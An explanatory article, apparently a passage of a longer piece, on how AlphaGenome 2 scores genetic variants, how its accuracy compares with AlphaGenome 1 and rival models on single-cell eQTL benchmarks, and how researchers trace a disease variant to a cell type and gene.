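The score depends on whether the signal is summed before or after taking the logarithm. Suppose a variant changes the signal at three letters from (3, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1). Both sum to 3, so summing first gives a score of log₂(3 + 1) − log₂(3 + 1) = 0. Taking the logarithm at each letter first gives 2 + 0 + 0 = 2 for the reference sequence and 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 for the altered one, a score of +1. The second method responds to how the signal is spread out as well as to its total, because logarithms compress tall peaks.

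In the software, these two options are named DIFF_LOG2_SUM and DIFF_SUM_LOG2, which are read from right to left. The recommended accessibility scorers sum first, so they will miss a variant that moves an open region by a few letters without changing how open it is overall. A researcher would see that change only in the tracks.

### Scorers for different measurements

The recommended scorers differ in which part of the prediction they keep and in how they compare the two versions:

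| Measurement | Part of the prediction kept | Comparison | Shows direction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk accessibility, transcription factor binding, CAGE | 501 letters around the variant | log₂ ratio of sums | Yes |
| Single-cell accessibility | 1,201 letters around the variant | log₂ ratio of sums | Yes |
| Histone marks | 2,001 letters around the variant | log₂ ratio of sums | Yes |
| CpG methylation | 1,201 letters around the variant | Difference in log odds at each CpG | Yes |
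| RNA along genes | Exons of each gene | Log ratio of means | Yes |
| Single-cell gene activity | One value per gene | Log ratio | Yes |
| Splice sites, splice site usage | Whole gene | Largest absolute difference | No |
| Splice junctions | Top splice sites | Largest absolute log ratio | No |
| Contacts between regions | 1 million letters around the variant | Mean absolute difference | No |

For a variant in a suspected enhancer, the accessibility score shows whether the change opens or closes the DNA around it, and the expression scores show which genes change in expression. CAGE measures where transcription starts, but its scorer covers only the DNA near the variant, so it gives little information about a gene 50,000 letters away.

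The expression scorers use the natural logarithm and add 0.001 instead of 1. This smaller constant makes a large difference when the signal is weak, as a 50% rise from three starting points shows:

| Reference → altered | Accessibility formula | Expression formula |
|---|---|---|
| 100 → 150 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| 10 → 15 | 0.54 | 0.41 |
| 0.2 → 0.3 | 0.12 | 0.40 |

A gene that is almost silent in a cell type can get nearly the same expression score as a highly active one. The software also has "active-allele" scorers, which give the larger of the two alleles' predicted signals instead of the difference between them. Researchers can use these scorers to filter out genes that the cell barely expresses.

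In the first model's *Nature* paper, Avsec and colleagues give an example of a large expression score. A change from A to C on chromosome 22 scored −1.52 for the gene *APOL4* in the sigmoid colon. Since e^−1.52 is about 0.22, the model predicted a 78% fall in the gene's RNA. GTEx data also associate the C with lower activity. Simulated mutations of the surrounding letters suggested that the variant damages a splice site and produces faulty RNA. A low expression score can therefore come from a splicing defect as well as from a broken enhancer or promoter, so the splicing scorers are worth running too.

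For splicing, Google DeepMind recommends combining three scores:

splicing score = max(splice sites) + max(splice site usage) + max(splice junctions) / 5

The first two terms compare probabilities and fractions, so neither can exceed 1. The junction term is a log ratio with no upper limit, and dividing it by 5 stops it from dominating the score. Suppose a variant lowers the probability of a splice site by 0.9, lowers the site's usage by 0.8 and reduces the RNA spanning a junction twentyfold. The natural logarithm of 20 is about 3, so the junction term adds 3/5 = 0.6 and the combined score is about 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.6 = 2.3.

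According to Google DeepMind's *Scoring variants on their splicing effect*, a guide to the first model, most variants score between 0 and 6, and those above 1 generally have a large effect. The guide gives no official cutoff. Because the formula uses absolute values, a high score can mean that the variant removes a splice site or creates a new one, and the researcher has to look at the tracks to find out which. For AlphaGenome 2, Google DeepMind advises using conditions with measured splicing or full-length RNA data.

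The methylation scorer compares log odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the methylated fraction. A fall from 0.8 to 0.5 at one CpG scores −1.39. The scorer leaves out any CpG that the variant itself creates or destroys, because there is nothing to compare it with. If a variant destroys a CpG whose methylation affects a gene, these scores will show only the effect on neighbouring CpGs.

### Comparing one variant across conditions

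Comparing scores across conditions requires using the same variant and scorer for each. The scores should also come from the same kind of track, such as tracks from the same single-cell sequencing protocol, because the added constant affects weak and strong signals differently. The output table labels each score as observed or imputed, which matters when one cell type has accessibility data and another doesn't.

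Suppose a variant has accessibility scores of −0.9 in activated T cells, −0.8 in resting T cells and −0.1 in neurons. If the signals are strong, the first two scores correspond to losses of 46% and 43%. The model clearly predicts an effect in T cells and little effect in neurons. But the difference between the two T-cell states is small, and the scores have no error bars to show whether it is meaningful.

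Taking the highest score from hundreds of conditions can overstate a variant's effect, because every prediction contains some error and the top-scoring condition is likely to be one where the error inflated the score. It helps to check whether related cells have similar scores. If a variant scores highly in one kind of monocyte and near zero in all the others, the effect may be real and very specific, but it is more suspect than one that appears across related cells. Averaging over all conditions instead would dilute a specific effect, just as a bulk measurement does.

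### Raw scores without quantiles

AlphaGenome 1 gives each variant a quantile score alongside the raw score. *Identifying severe COVID-19 risk variants modulating enhancer reporter activity in lung cells* explains that the quantile score ranks the variant's prediction against predictions for common variants from gnomAD, a public catalogue of human genetic variation. Quantile scores near 1 or −1 are the most extreme. AlphaGenome 2 gives only raw scores.

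An output table in Google DeepMind's *Batch variant scoring* shows why the ranking is useful. For one variant in T cells, AlphaGenome 1 gave a raw score of −0.0038 for accessibility and −0.0015 for H3K27ac, a histone mark of active enhancers. The H3K27ac score was closer to zero but more unusual, with a quantile score of −0.37 compared with −0.22 for accessibility, though neither was remarkable.

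Researchers can also use quantiles to compare effects across measurements. *Multi-layered functional genomics prioritizes candidate effectors and regulatory mechanisms of ankylosing spondylitis* used them on five variants linked to that disease, a form of arthritis of the spine. In that study, a variant assigned to the gene *ACTB* reached the top 1% in six categories, including accessibility and RNA. AlphaGenome 2's raw scores can't be compared directly in this way, because a log₂ ratio over 501 letters and a natural log ratio over a gene's exons have different typical sizes.

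However, a high quantile only means that a prediction is large compared with those for common variants, most of which do very little. In the same Google DeepMind table, a different variant had a quantile score of 0.96 for the RNA of one gene in skin. Its raw score was 0.0049, a predicted change of about half a percent. A researcher who sees only the quantile might mistake this for a strong effect.

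A large quantile somewhere in the results is also unsurprising, because the table has 121,956 rows for four variants, or about 30,000 per variant. If 1% of common variants pass a threshold in each row, a common variant will pass it about 300 times on average.

Raw scores may also be hard to compare between places in the genome, even for one measurement. *Distance-Dependent Miscalibration of AlphaGenome Regulatory Effect Scores Against Experimental Ground Truth* (2026) compares the first model's expression scores with reporter-assay measurements of 20,549 variants in 15 promoters and enhancers. The predicted effects were typically 2.3 times as spread out as the measured ones within 500 letters of a gene's start, but a tenth as spread out at least 10,000 letters away. On this evidence, a cutoff that suits promoters would miss most variants in distant enhancers.

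Part of this pattern may come from the assay, which separates an enhancer from the gene's other enhancers and changes its distance to the gene. Even a perfect model of the natural gene could therefore predict smaller effects than the assay measures. Differences in scale explain little of the poor result, since rescaling the scores at each location raised the detection of variants with a measurable effect only from 0.56 to 0.59, where 0.5 is chance, and the gain was within the margin of error.

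Google DeepMind has no recommended cutoff for calling a variant harmful, according to a team member quoted in the preprint. AlphaGenome 2 users can build their own comparison by scoring, say, 1,000 common variants with the same scorer and condition. If only 12 have a larger absolute score than the candidate, it ranks in about the top 1%. Choosing comparison variants about as far from the gene as the candidate would reduce the problem with distance. Quantiles from AlphaGenome 1 would not work, because a new model's raw scores can have a different distribution. The AVI score, which Kohli and Avsec introduced with the first model's predictions, provides a single ranking of variants across the genome.

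### Molecular effect, disease risk and certainty

A high effect score means the model predicts a large molecular change in a cell, but many such changes do no harm. A cell may tolerate losing half the RNA from a gene, or the affected cell type may have nothing to do with the disease. Avsec and colleagues found that variants thought to influence traits were more likely than matched controls to have very high scores, but most of them still fell below a strict threshold, particularly those from GWAS. Researchers can therefore use a high score to move a variant up a list of candidates, but they have only weak grounds for dismissing a variant because its score is low.

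To use a score as clinical evidence, researchers first calibrate it against variants already known to be harmful or harmless. *Gene- and domain-aware calibration increases the clinical utility of variant effect predictors* describes this calibration for three programs that assess changes to proteins. Calibrating them separately for each of 132 genes raised the median share of variants that could receive evidence, from 68% to 80%. AlphaGenome 2 scores have no such calibration, and Google DeepMind's terms forbid using the model's output for clinical decisions.

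The score also doesn't measure how much a variant raises a person's risk. For a variant that acts through one gene, the effect on disease depends roughly on two quantities:

effect on disease ≈ effect on the gene's activity × effect of that activity on disease

AlphaGenome 2 estimates how a variant changes gene activity, not how it changes disease risk. A variant that halves the activity of an unimportant gene may leave risk unchanged, while a 10% change in a sensitive gene could matter more. Other variants and the environment also affect risk. Most people who carry a variant have it on only one of their two copies of the chromosome. If it halves a gene's output on that copy from 100 to 50, the expression score is −0.69, but the person's total output falls from 200 to 150, a loss of 25%.

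The score compares the altered letter with the reference letter, but the reference letter is sometimes the one that raises risk. In that case, a score of −0.5 means that the risk letter is associated with higher predicted activity. A researcher who misreads the sign could look for a drug that pushes the gene's activity in the wrong direction.

A score gives the size of a predicted effect, not the probability that the prediction is correct. The COVID-19 study kept only AlphaGenome 1 predictions with quantile scores beyond ±0.99 and called them "high-confidence", although a quantile only ranks predictions by size. The filter is still reasonable, because larger predictions more often have the right direction. AlphaGenome 1 got the direction right for nine in ten of its strongest predictions on GTEx eQTLs, but those variants were already likely to affect a gene, so that figure isn't the chance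 that a prediction for a new variant is correct. The threshold used to select those predictions also doesn't carry over to AlphaGenome 2.

A score near zero is just as ambiguous, because the variant may do nothing or the model may have failed to connect a distant enhancer with its gene. Avsec and colleagues listed estimates of certainty among the things that would make predictions easier to interpret. The eight teacher models behind AlphaGenome 2 could have provided a rough estimate, since a score is less certain when their predictions differ more. But the student model learned only their average, so a score of −0.5 looks the same whether all eight predicted −0.5 or half predicted −1 and half predicted 0.

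## How accurate it is beside the first model and its rivals

The main published test of AlphaGenome 2 uses eQTLs from TenK10K, an Australian cohort with both genome sequences and single-cell RNA data. At 90% precision, AlphaGenome 2 found 30% of the causal variants, compared with 16% for a version of AlphaGenome 1 fine-tuned on single-cell data. Gayoso and colleagues report that AlphaGenome 2 also predicted the effects of eQTLs better than specialised single-cell models did. Google DeepMind, which developed the model, ran these tests.

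### The TenK10K test

The first phase of TenK10K covers 1,925 people and more than five million of their blood cells. Researchers sorted the cells into 28 immune cell types, including several kinds of T cell, B cell and monocyte, and looked for eQTLs in each. OneK1K, an earlier and smaller cohort, had only 14 types. The finer division makes the test harder for a model that doesn't distinguish well between related cells. It also leaves less data for each type, with only about 100 cells per person for the average type and far fewer for the rarest.

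Researchers get the right answers for such a test by fine-mapping the eQTLs. Benchmarks usually count a variant as causal if fine-mapping gives it a probability above 0.9 of being so. As controls, they use variants with a probability close to zero that lie about as far from the gene. They match the distances because causal variants cluster near the starts of genes, so a program that ranked variants by distance alone would otherwise do quite well.

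The causal variants are therefore only putatively causal. If their average probability is 0.95, about one in twenty is not causal, and a perfect model would be penalized for predicting that it has no effect. Some controls may also have real effects that are too weak to detect with 1,925 donors. If a model correctly predicts one of these effects, the prediction is counted as a false positive.

The selection also makes the test easier in one respect. Fine-mapping can single out a variant only if it has a fairly strong effect and isn't nearly always inherited with another variant close by. The test therefore mostly leaves out rare variants and tightly linked groups, where a sequence model would be most useful.

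To get the recall, researchers rank all the variants by the size of the model's effect score. They then accept variants from the top of the list and go down as far as they can while nine in ten of those accepted are causal. A hit is a causal variant above that cutoff. For 1,000 causal variants, the results work out as follows:

| | AlphaGenome 1, fine-tuned | AlphaGenome 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Variants picked | 178 | 333 |
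| Causal variants among them | 160 | 300 |
| Controls picked by mistake | 18 | 33 |
| Causal variants missed | 840 | 700 |

AlphaGenome 2 finds 140 more causal variants at the same precision, which is a large improvement, but it still misses 700, only a sixth fewer than before. It may well predict some effect for many of these, but too many controls score at least as high. A researcher who can accept more false leads could lower the cutoff and recover some of them.

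A fine-tuned version of AlphaGenome 1 was a reasonable baseline. With the standard version, the comparison would have had to use the nearest bulk tracks for many of the 28 cell types, so the gap would probably have been wider. Most laboratories that used AlphaGenome 1 used the standard version, so for them the improvement may be larger than 16% to 30%.

### Why 90% precision doesn't carry over to a GWAS region

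Precision depends on how many controls the test contains. If the model picks a share *r* of *C* causal variants and a share *f* of *N* controls, then

precision = *rC* / (*rC* + *fN*)

If the test had one control for every causal variant, the 33 mistakes would come from 1,000 controls, so *f* would be 3.3%. With ten controls for every causal variant, they would come from 10,000 controls, so *f* would be 0.33%. Recall and precision are the same in both cases, but the model in the second case mistakes a control for a causal variant one-tenth as often.

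The difference matters outside the test. If the same cutoff were applied to 100 GWAS regions, each with one causal variant and 99 bystanders, the model would pick about 30 of the 100 causal variants for either value of *f*. If *f* is 3.3%, it would also pick about 330 bystanders, and only 8% of its picks would be causal. If *f* is 0.33%, it would pick about 33 bystanders, and 48% of its picks would be causal, which is still well below 90%.

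Precision in a real region could be higher or lower than in this example. It would be higher if fine-mapping had already ruled out most of the 99 non-causal variants. It could be lower if the causal variant for a disease has a weaker effect on gene activity than the eQTLs in the test, or acts in a cell type outside the blood. The 90% is useful for comparing two models on the same variants, but it is not the chance that a high-scoring variant in a new region is causal.

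The 30% is also a single figure for 28 cell types. Studies find more eQTLs in abundant cells, so if researchers pool the variants, the result will mostly reflect a few common types. For example, if 900 of the 1,000 causal variants came from common types with a recall of 32% and 100 came from rare types with a recall of 12%, the overall recall would still be 30%. Someone studying a rare dendritic cell needs the recall for that cell type, or at least for types of similar abundance.

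### The direction of effect

In the second TenK10K result, AlphaGenome 2 scored 43% and the fine-tuned AlphaGenome 1 scored 23%. Newzroom dot Africa calls what was measured "directional gene effects", which 文婷 explains as the ability to judge whether a variant makes a gene more or less active. Лищук writes of direct effects on genes, which would mean something else and looks like a mistranslation of "directional".

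The 43% is most likely the share of eQTLs with a prediction strong enough to have the right direction nine times in ten, which is the measure Avsec and colleagues used for AlphaGenome 1 on GTEx data. It can't be the share of all variants for which the model gets the direction right, because tossing a coin would give 50%. If that reading is right, AlphaGenome 2 would make 430 such predictions for every 1,000 eQTLs, and about 387 would be right. The fine-tuned AlphaGenome 1 would make 230 and get about 207 right.

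This figure is understandably higher than the 30%. In a test of direction, every variant is a likely eQTL, and the model only has to choose between up and down. In the other test, it has to separate eQTLs from controls. Multiplying the two percentages wouldn't give the share of variants that pass both tests, because a variant with a large predicted effect is likely to pass both.

On TenK10K, AlphaGenome 2 reached 43% and the fine-tuned AlphaGenome 1 reached 23%. This is the more meaningful comparison because both models were tested on the same data. AlphaGenome 1 reached 41% on the earlier measure on GTEx, but that score isn't directly comparable with AlphaGenome 2's 43%. GTEx measures bulk tissue, mostly from organs other than blood, and the two studies have different donors and different power to detect weak effects. The fine-tuned AlphaGenome 1's lower score on TenK10K suggests that the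 single-cell test is harder.

### Chromatin accessibility

Both TenK10K figures concern gene activity. Gayoso and colleagues report that AlphaGenome 2 also better predicts chromatin accessibility in particular cell types and how variants change it.

Researchers test the second ability much as they do with eQTLs. They find variants associated with how open the DNA is, fine-map them, and check whether the model gives them high scores. This task is simpler for a sequence model in one way, because the model doesn't have to predict which distant gene an enhancer controls. The variant usually lies inside the open stretch it affects, and Google DeepMind's recommended scorer for single-cell accessibility uses only the 1,201 letters around the variant.

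Comparing the two kinds of test can therefore show where a prediction goes wrong, which a single score for gene activity can't do. Suppose a variant closes an enhancer in monocytes and halves the activity of a gene 80,000 letters away. If a model predicts the closing but no change in the gene's activity, it has captured the effect on the binding site but not the link between the enhancer and the gene. If it predicts neither, it probably missed the binding site.

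Measured accessibility is also very sparse in single cells. A cell has only two copies of most DNA, so an enhancer can yield only a few fragments however open it is, whereas an active gene may have hundreds of RNA copies. Laboratories need many cells of the same type to get a clean accessibility track, which limits training data and tests for rare cell types.

### Telling related cell types apart

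Part of the improvement from 16% to 30% on TenK10K could come from better predictions of effects that many immune cells share, so this result alone does not show that AlphaGenome 2 distinguishes related cells. For example, if a variant halved a gene's activity in all 28 cell types, a model that predicted the same loss in every cell type would score 28 hits without distinguishing between them.

A stricter test would use only the difference between two cell types. For a variant, researchers would check whether the predicted difference between its effects in, say, CD4 and CD8 T cells matches the measured difference. For gene activity without any variant, they can compare the predicted and measured differences in each gene's activity between the two cell types.

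Differentiation, in which a stem cell turns into a mature cell, provides many such contrasts because each stage is closely related to the next. Лищук reports that AlphaGenome 2 predicts changes in gene activity during differentiation better than the first model. This result bears more directly on the original complaint about AlphaGenome 1 than the eQTL results do, since a model that barely distinguishes two stages will predict almost no change between them.

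The choice of measure matters a great deal here. Suppose three genes change as follows between a stem cell and a mature cell:

| Gene | Measured activity | Measured change (log₂) | Predicted activity | Predicted change (log₂) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 → 25 | −2.0 | 60 → 50 | −0.26 |
| B | 50 → 50 | 0.0 | 50 → 50 | 0.00 |
| C | 20 → 80 | +2.0 | 40 → 50 | +0.32 |

The measured and predicted changes have a correlation above 0.99, but the predicted changes are about a seventh as large as the measured ones. Correlation ignores scale, so a model can score very well on it and still predict far too small a difference between the two stages. A researcher who wants to know how different the cells are also needs the slope of predicted against measured change, which is about 0.15 in this example and would ideally be 1.

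*BEND 2.0* (2026), an independent benchmark, indicates how much harder it is to predict differences between cells than averages across them. It uses laboratory measurements by Siraj and colleagues, who tested the same mutations in HepG2, a liver cancer cell line, and K562, the leukaemia line. Across 128 stretches of regulatory DNA, the predictions of a model listed as AlphaGenome had a correlation of 0.532 with the mutations' average effect in the two lines and 0.398 with the difference in effect between them. The model is probably AlphaGenome 1, since the benchmark came out in the same month as AlphaGenome 2.

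Squaring the correlations gives the share of the variation that the predictions account for, about 28% for the average effect and 16% for the difference. Some of this gap comes from the measurements, however. If each measurement has random noise with variance σ², then

noise in the average = σ²/2

noise in the difference = 2σ²

The difference has four times as much noise as the average, and usually less real variation. For example, suppose the true averages have a variance of 1, the true differences a variance of 0.5, and each measurement a noise variance of 0.25. A perfect model would then have a correlation of 0.71 with the measured differences and 0.94 with the measured averages. Noise of this size could account for the whole drop from 0.532 to 0.398.

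HepG2 and K562 come from different organs and share fewer transcription factors than two kinds of T cell do. The true differences between closely related cells are smaller but the noise is the same, so the best possible correlation is lower. A low score for CD4 against CD8 cells would therefore be hard to interpret without an estimate of the noise. Researchers can estimate it by splitting the donors into two halves and checking how well the differences between cell types in one half predict those in the other.

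### Models trained on single cells

Other groups had been working on the same problem for several years. Gayoso and colleagues compare AlphaGenome 2 with two specialised models. They class one of these both as a model trained on single cells and as a model that takes the cell as an input.

That description would fit scooby, which Hingerl, Martens and colleagues present as a way to predict RNA and epigenomic profiles for individual cells from DNA. (Alexander Karollus worked on both scooby and AlphaGenome 2.) Scooby's developers fine-tuned Borzoi, which had already learned a good deal about regulatory DNA, and added a decoder. The decoder takes the cell's position in a precomputed embedding, where cells with similar profiles lie close together, and uses it to turn Borzoi's representation of the DNA into predicted RNA and accessibility for that cell.

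Scooby processes a stretch of DNA once and can then make predictions for 100,000 cells with only a small calculation for each, whereas AlphaGenome 2 has to run its whole network again for each condition. But scooby adds cell information late in the network, which brought little benefit when Gayoso and colleagues tried it in their own. This may limit scooby's accuracy too, although a result from one network may not apply to another.

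It may seem that training on individual cells should give a model much more information than training on pseudobulks. For cells in the same state, it gives none. A common way to fit counts is the Poisson loss. If *n* cells have the same predicted count λ and observed counts *y*₁ to *y*ₙ, the total loss is

Σ(λ − *y*ᵢ ln λ) = *n*λ − (Σ*y*ᵢ) ln λ

The individual counts appear only as their sum, the pseudobulk. If 100 cells contain seven RNA copies in total, the model learns the same thing about λ whether those copies are in seven different cells or all in one. Training on single cells helps only when the cells differ in ways the labels don't capture, such as a gradual change during differentiation. A model like scooby can follow that change from cell to cell, whereas a pseudobulk would average it or divide it into stages.

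Decima, from the drug company Genentech, takes the pseudobulk approach. Its developers also started from Borzoi, and trained it on data from more than 22 million cells grouped by cell type, tissue and disease. Decima predicts one value per gene for each group. Including diseased tissue helps researchers see, for instance, how a gene's regulation differs between healthy and fibrotic lung. But a single value per gene doesn't show which stretches of DNA are open, so a researcher has to infer the enhancers by changing the DNA and checking how the value changes. Each group also has its own output weights, as in AlphaGenome 1, so adding a cell type requires more training.

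*MUSS* (2026), a newer rival from the Lotfollahi group, is a multi-scale sequence model for gene regulation in single cells. It appeared in the same month as AlphaGenome 2, so it is unlikely to be one of the two specialised models in the comparison.

Scooby and Decima are both built on Borzoi and share its limit of 524,000 DNA letters. If they are the two specialised models in the comparison, this may help explain why AlphaGenome 2 outperformed them even on their own cohorts.

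### Models that take the cell as an input

Conditional models differ mainly in how they describe the cell. Corgi, from the Max Planck Institute for Molecular Genetics in Berlin, uses the activity of genes that make transcription factors and other regulators. These regulators largely determine which enhancers a cell can use. A researcher can set one factor's activity to zero and see what the model predicts, which is much harder with an embedding of 256 numbers that have no individual meaning.

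However, RNA levels don't fully show which regulators are active. NF-κB, a transcription factor central to inflammation, stays outside the cell nucleus until a signal releases it. A cell can therefore switch on NF-κB's target genes before the level of NF-κB RNA changes. A model that receives only the activity of regulator genes may miss this. AlphaGenome 2's cell encoder receives the cell's wider gene activity, so it might recognise the state from the target genes.

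Other conditional models take a map of open chromatin from the cell. The map shows where the enhancers are, which makes it much easier to predict RNA or histone marks in an unfamiliar cell type. But a laboratory has to make the map first, and many single-cell atlases contain only RNA. The map can also be a disadvantage when scoring variants. If a variant would close an enhancer, the map still shows that enhancer as open because it comes from cells without the variant, so a network that has learned to rely on the map will underestimate the variant's effect. AlphaGenome 2's condition contains no positions along the DNA, so the network can't read enhancer locations directly from it.

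Gayoso and colleagues credit earlier conditional models with filling in missing measurements and making predictions for unseen samples, which are also two of AlphaGenome 2's selling points. AlphaGenome 2 is therefore new mainly in where the condition enters the model and how well the model performs, rather than in the idea of conditioning.

### DNA language models

DNA language models learn from sequence alone, without laboratory measurements of gene regulation. The best known is Evo 2, from the Arc Institute. Its developers trained it on about nine trillion letters of DNA from bacteria, plants, animals and other organisms. It predicts each letter from those before it. The largest version has 40 billion adjustable numbers, nearly 90 times as many as AlphaGenome 1.

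To score a variant, a researcher compares how probable the model finds the two sequences:

score = ln P(altered sequence) − ln P(reference sequence)

If the altered sequence is half as probable as the original, the score is ln 0.5, or −0.69. A strongly negative score suggests that natural selection has tended to remove such changes. The score can be very informative for variants that damage a protein, because distantly related species often share the same letters at important positions.

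The score is much less useful for identifying which cell type a variant acts in. Evo 2 receives only DNA, so it gives a variant the same score for all 28 immune cell types. The score also doesn't show whether a variant raises or lowers a gene's activity. A variant that doubles the activity and one that halves it may both be rare in evolution, and both would then get negative scores.

Evo 2 can also miss the effects of common variants. A variant that lowers a gene's activity in monocytes by a third may do so little harm that selection has hardly acted on it. Evo 2 then has no basis for assigning the altered sequence a low probability, even though the molecular effect is easy to measure. Researchers can train an additional model on Evo 2's internal representation of the DNA to predict measurements in particular cells, but the result is a sequence-to-function model built on top of a language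 model.

NTv3, from the company InstaDeep, combines the two approaches. Its developers first trained it to fill in hidden letters in the genomes of many species, then trained it further on laboratory tracks from 24 of them. Like AlphaGenome 1, it has a fixed catalogue of outputs, so it can predict differences between tissues.

*BEND 2.0* directly compares NTv3 and AlphaGenome on predicting differences in gene activity between tissues. AlphaGenome's predictions had a correlation of 0.775 with the measured differences, against 0.594 for the 650-million-parameter version of NTv3. The researchers used the measured activity to choose which tissues to compare, so the test focuses on differences they already knew existed. This is a fair way to compare two models, but a user who doesn't know in advance which tissues differ faces a harder task. The test also provides little evidence about how well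 the models predict differences between two states of the same cell, which may be much smaller than those between two tissues.

### The models side by side

| Model | DNA letters read at once | Main outputs | Finest description of the cell | Retraining for a new cell type | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGenome 2 | Up to 1,048,576 | RNA, splicing, accessibility, histone marks, factor binding, methylation, contacts | Cell type or state | No, if the user has human single-cell RNA data | Promised after journal publication |
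| AlphaGenome 1 | Up to 1,048,576 | The same apart from methylation, plus PRO-cap | Bulk tissue, cell type or cell line | Yes | Available |
| Borzoi | 524,288 | RNA, accessibility, histone marks, factor binding | Bulk tissue, cell type or cell line | Yes | Available |
| scooby | 524,288 | RNA and accessibility | Individual cell | Usually, for a new dataset | Available |
| Decima | 524,288 | One activity value per gene | Cell type in a given tissue and disease | Yes | Available |
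| NTv3 | Up to about 1 million | Probabilities of letters, and laboratory tracks | Bulk tissue, cell type or cell line | Yes | Available |
| Evo 2 | Up to about 1 million | Probabilities of letters | None | Needs an added model to predict for any cell type | Available |

Google DeepMind offers AlphaGenome 2 in four input lengths, from 16,384 letters up to the maximum. The shortest takes less computation, but for a gene in the middle of the input it leaves out any enhancer more than about 8,000 letters away.

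The older models have the practical advantage of open weights, which let a laboratory run a model on its own computers, fine-tune it, and examine its internal layers. Google DeepMind provides the weights of AlphaGenome 1 through Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Until it does the same for AlphaGenome 2, outside groups can test the new model's predictions but can't repeat the experiment in which Gayoso and colleagues moved the condition to different parts of the network.

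Only some of the accuracy figures for these models are comparable. The 30% and 16% come from the same TenK10K test, as do the 43% and 23%. Gayoso and colleagues also ran the same eQTL tests on AlphaGenome 2 and the two specialised models, so those three can be ranked directly, at least for the cohorts they chose. The 0.775 and 0.594 in *BEND 2.0* can also be compared with each other, but if the AlphaGenome in that benchmark is the first model, they don't measure how far AlphaGenome 2 is ahead of NTv3.

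The GTEx results for AlphaGenome 1 and Borzoi come from a third test, on bulk tissue. Results from different tests can't be combined reliably, for instance by adding two earlier margins to get AlphaGenome 2's lead over Borzoi on TenK10K. A model's lead can change with the variants tested, because each test has its own mix of strong and weak effects and of near and distant enhancers.

Researchers could score Evo 2 on only half of the TenK10K test. They could rank the causal variants and controls by how improbable each change is under the model, then calculate its recall at 90% precision. To predict the direction of effect, they would first have to train an additional model on measurements of gene activity.

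## Tracing a disease variant to a cell type and a gene

A GWAS points to a region of DNA, but most drugs act on a protein. To get from one to the other, a researcher has to establish five premises, and AlphaGenome 2 offers evidence for the first four:

| Premise | What AlphaGenome 2 contributes | What other evidence can settle it |
|---|---|---|
| This variant is the causal one | Effect scores for every candidate | Fine-mapping in several populations, editing the single letter |
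| It acts in this cell type | Scores for the same variant in different conditions | Single-cell eQTLs, maps of open DNA in those cells |
| It changes this gene | Expression scores for the genes within reach | eQTLs, contact maps, deleting the enhancer |
| It moves the gene in this direction | The sign of the expression score | eQTLs, editing the single letter |
| That change drives the disease | Nothing directly | Experiments on the gene itself, rare variants that break it, drug trials |

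A researcher who is 80% sure of each of the five premises, given the ones before it, should be only 33% sure of all five (0.8⁵). The model's evidence for the first four comes from the same calculation, so one error can make the evidence for all four wrong but still consistent.

### What each premise requires

For the first premise, a researcher can combine the model's score with the probability from fine-mapping, using Bayes' rule:

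updated probability of variant *i* = *p*ᵢ*L*ᵢ / Σ *p*ⱼ*L*ⱼ

Here *p* is the fine-mapping probability, and *L* is the share of causal variants with such a score divided by the share of non-causal variants with one. On the TenK10K eQTLs, AlphaGenome 2 picked 30% of the causal variants. If it also picked 3.3% of the controls, *L* is about 9 for a variant it picks and 0.72 for one it doesn't.

In a region with seven candidate variants that fine-mapping can't separate, each has a 14% probability of being causal. If the model picks one of them, that variant's probability rises to 68%. If it picks two, each gets 42%, and if it picks none, all seven stay at 14%. If the false-pick rate were 0.33% instead of 3.3%, the probability for a single pick would rise to 96%. The calculation assumes that exactly one of the seven is causal and that disease variants behave like eQTLs in blood cells.

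That last assumption is doubtful. Gayoso and colleagues point to a systematic gap between eQTLs and the regions found by GWAS. One plausible reason is natural selection, which tends to keep large changes in important genes rare. The most easily detected eQTLs may therefore affect genes whose activity matters little. For a disease variant, *L* could be well below 9.

The list of candidates can also be incomplete. Newzroom dot Africa cites a 2025 review that found that over 90% of the GWAS published as of 2023 were on people of European descent. If the causal variant is common in West Africa but rare in Europe, a European study may leave it off the list, and the model will then rank only non-causal variants. More diverse studies would help to complete the list and to narrow it.

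The second premise combines two claims, that the variant has a molecular effect in a particular cell type and that this effect influences the disease. A variant may affect a gene in both liver cells and T cells, for example, while only the effect in T cells influences the disease. AlphaGenome 2 can predict which cells the variant has a molecular effect in, but researchers need other evidence to find out which of those cells matter for the disease. For instance, they can check whether likely causal variants for the same disease are concentrated in DNA that is active in those cells.

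It can also be hard to trace a variant to a single gene. One enhancer can serve several genes, so a variant may lower the activity of two neighbouring genes at once. The model can give both a negative score, but the scores don't show which gene the disease depends on. Once that gene is known, the sign of its score suggests whether a drug should block or boost the gene's product.

The fifth premise is outside what AlphaGenome 2 can predict, as it was for AlphaGenome 1. Žiga Avsec told Scientific American that predicting from the genome how a disease manifests is extremely hard, and that AlphaGenome 1 "is not able to magically predict that". He saw it as useful for narrowing down the pool of possible mutations.

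Geneticists can get some evidence for the fifth premise from Mendelian randomization, which uses inherited variants as a natural experiment on the gene. With one variant, the estimate is a simple ratio:

effect of the gene on disease = effect of the variant on disease / effect of the variant on the gene

Suppose each copy of a risk letter raises the logarithm of the odds of disease by 0.10 and the logarithm of the gene's activity by 0.20, a ratio of 0.5. A drug that cut the gene's activity by a third, or about 0.40 on the log scale, would be expected to lower the log odds by 0.20, an 18% fall in the odds. This assumes that the variant affects the disease only through that gene, and that changing the gene's activity with a drug in middle age has the same effect as a small lifelong difference in activity. The effect on the gene should come from an eQTL study rather than a prediction, because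 AlphaGenome 1 predicted effect sizes badly.

### The gene desert on chromosome 21

James Lee's group had already tested all five premises in the laboratory for one region. In *A disease-associated gene desert directs macrophage inflammation through ETS2* (2024), Stankey, Bourges and colleagues studied a stretch of chromosome 21 that contains no protein-coding genes. GWAS had associated it with four inflammatory diseases: inflammatory bowel disease, ankylosing spondylitis, primary sclerosing cholangitis (which scars the bile ducts) and Takayasu's arteritis (which affects large arteries).

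The group first looked for the cell type and gene involved. Histone marks showed an active enhancer in monocytes and macrophages. Contact data from monocytes showed the region touching the promoter of *ETS2*, about 290,000 letters away, even though other candidate genes were closer. People with the risk version of the region also had more *ETS2* RNA in their monocytes, and this association had the same genetic pattern as the association with disease. Researchers use this comparison, called colocalization, to judge whether two associations share a causal variant or have separate causal variants that are close together.

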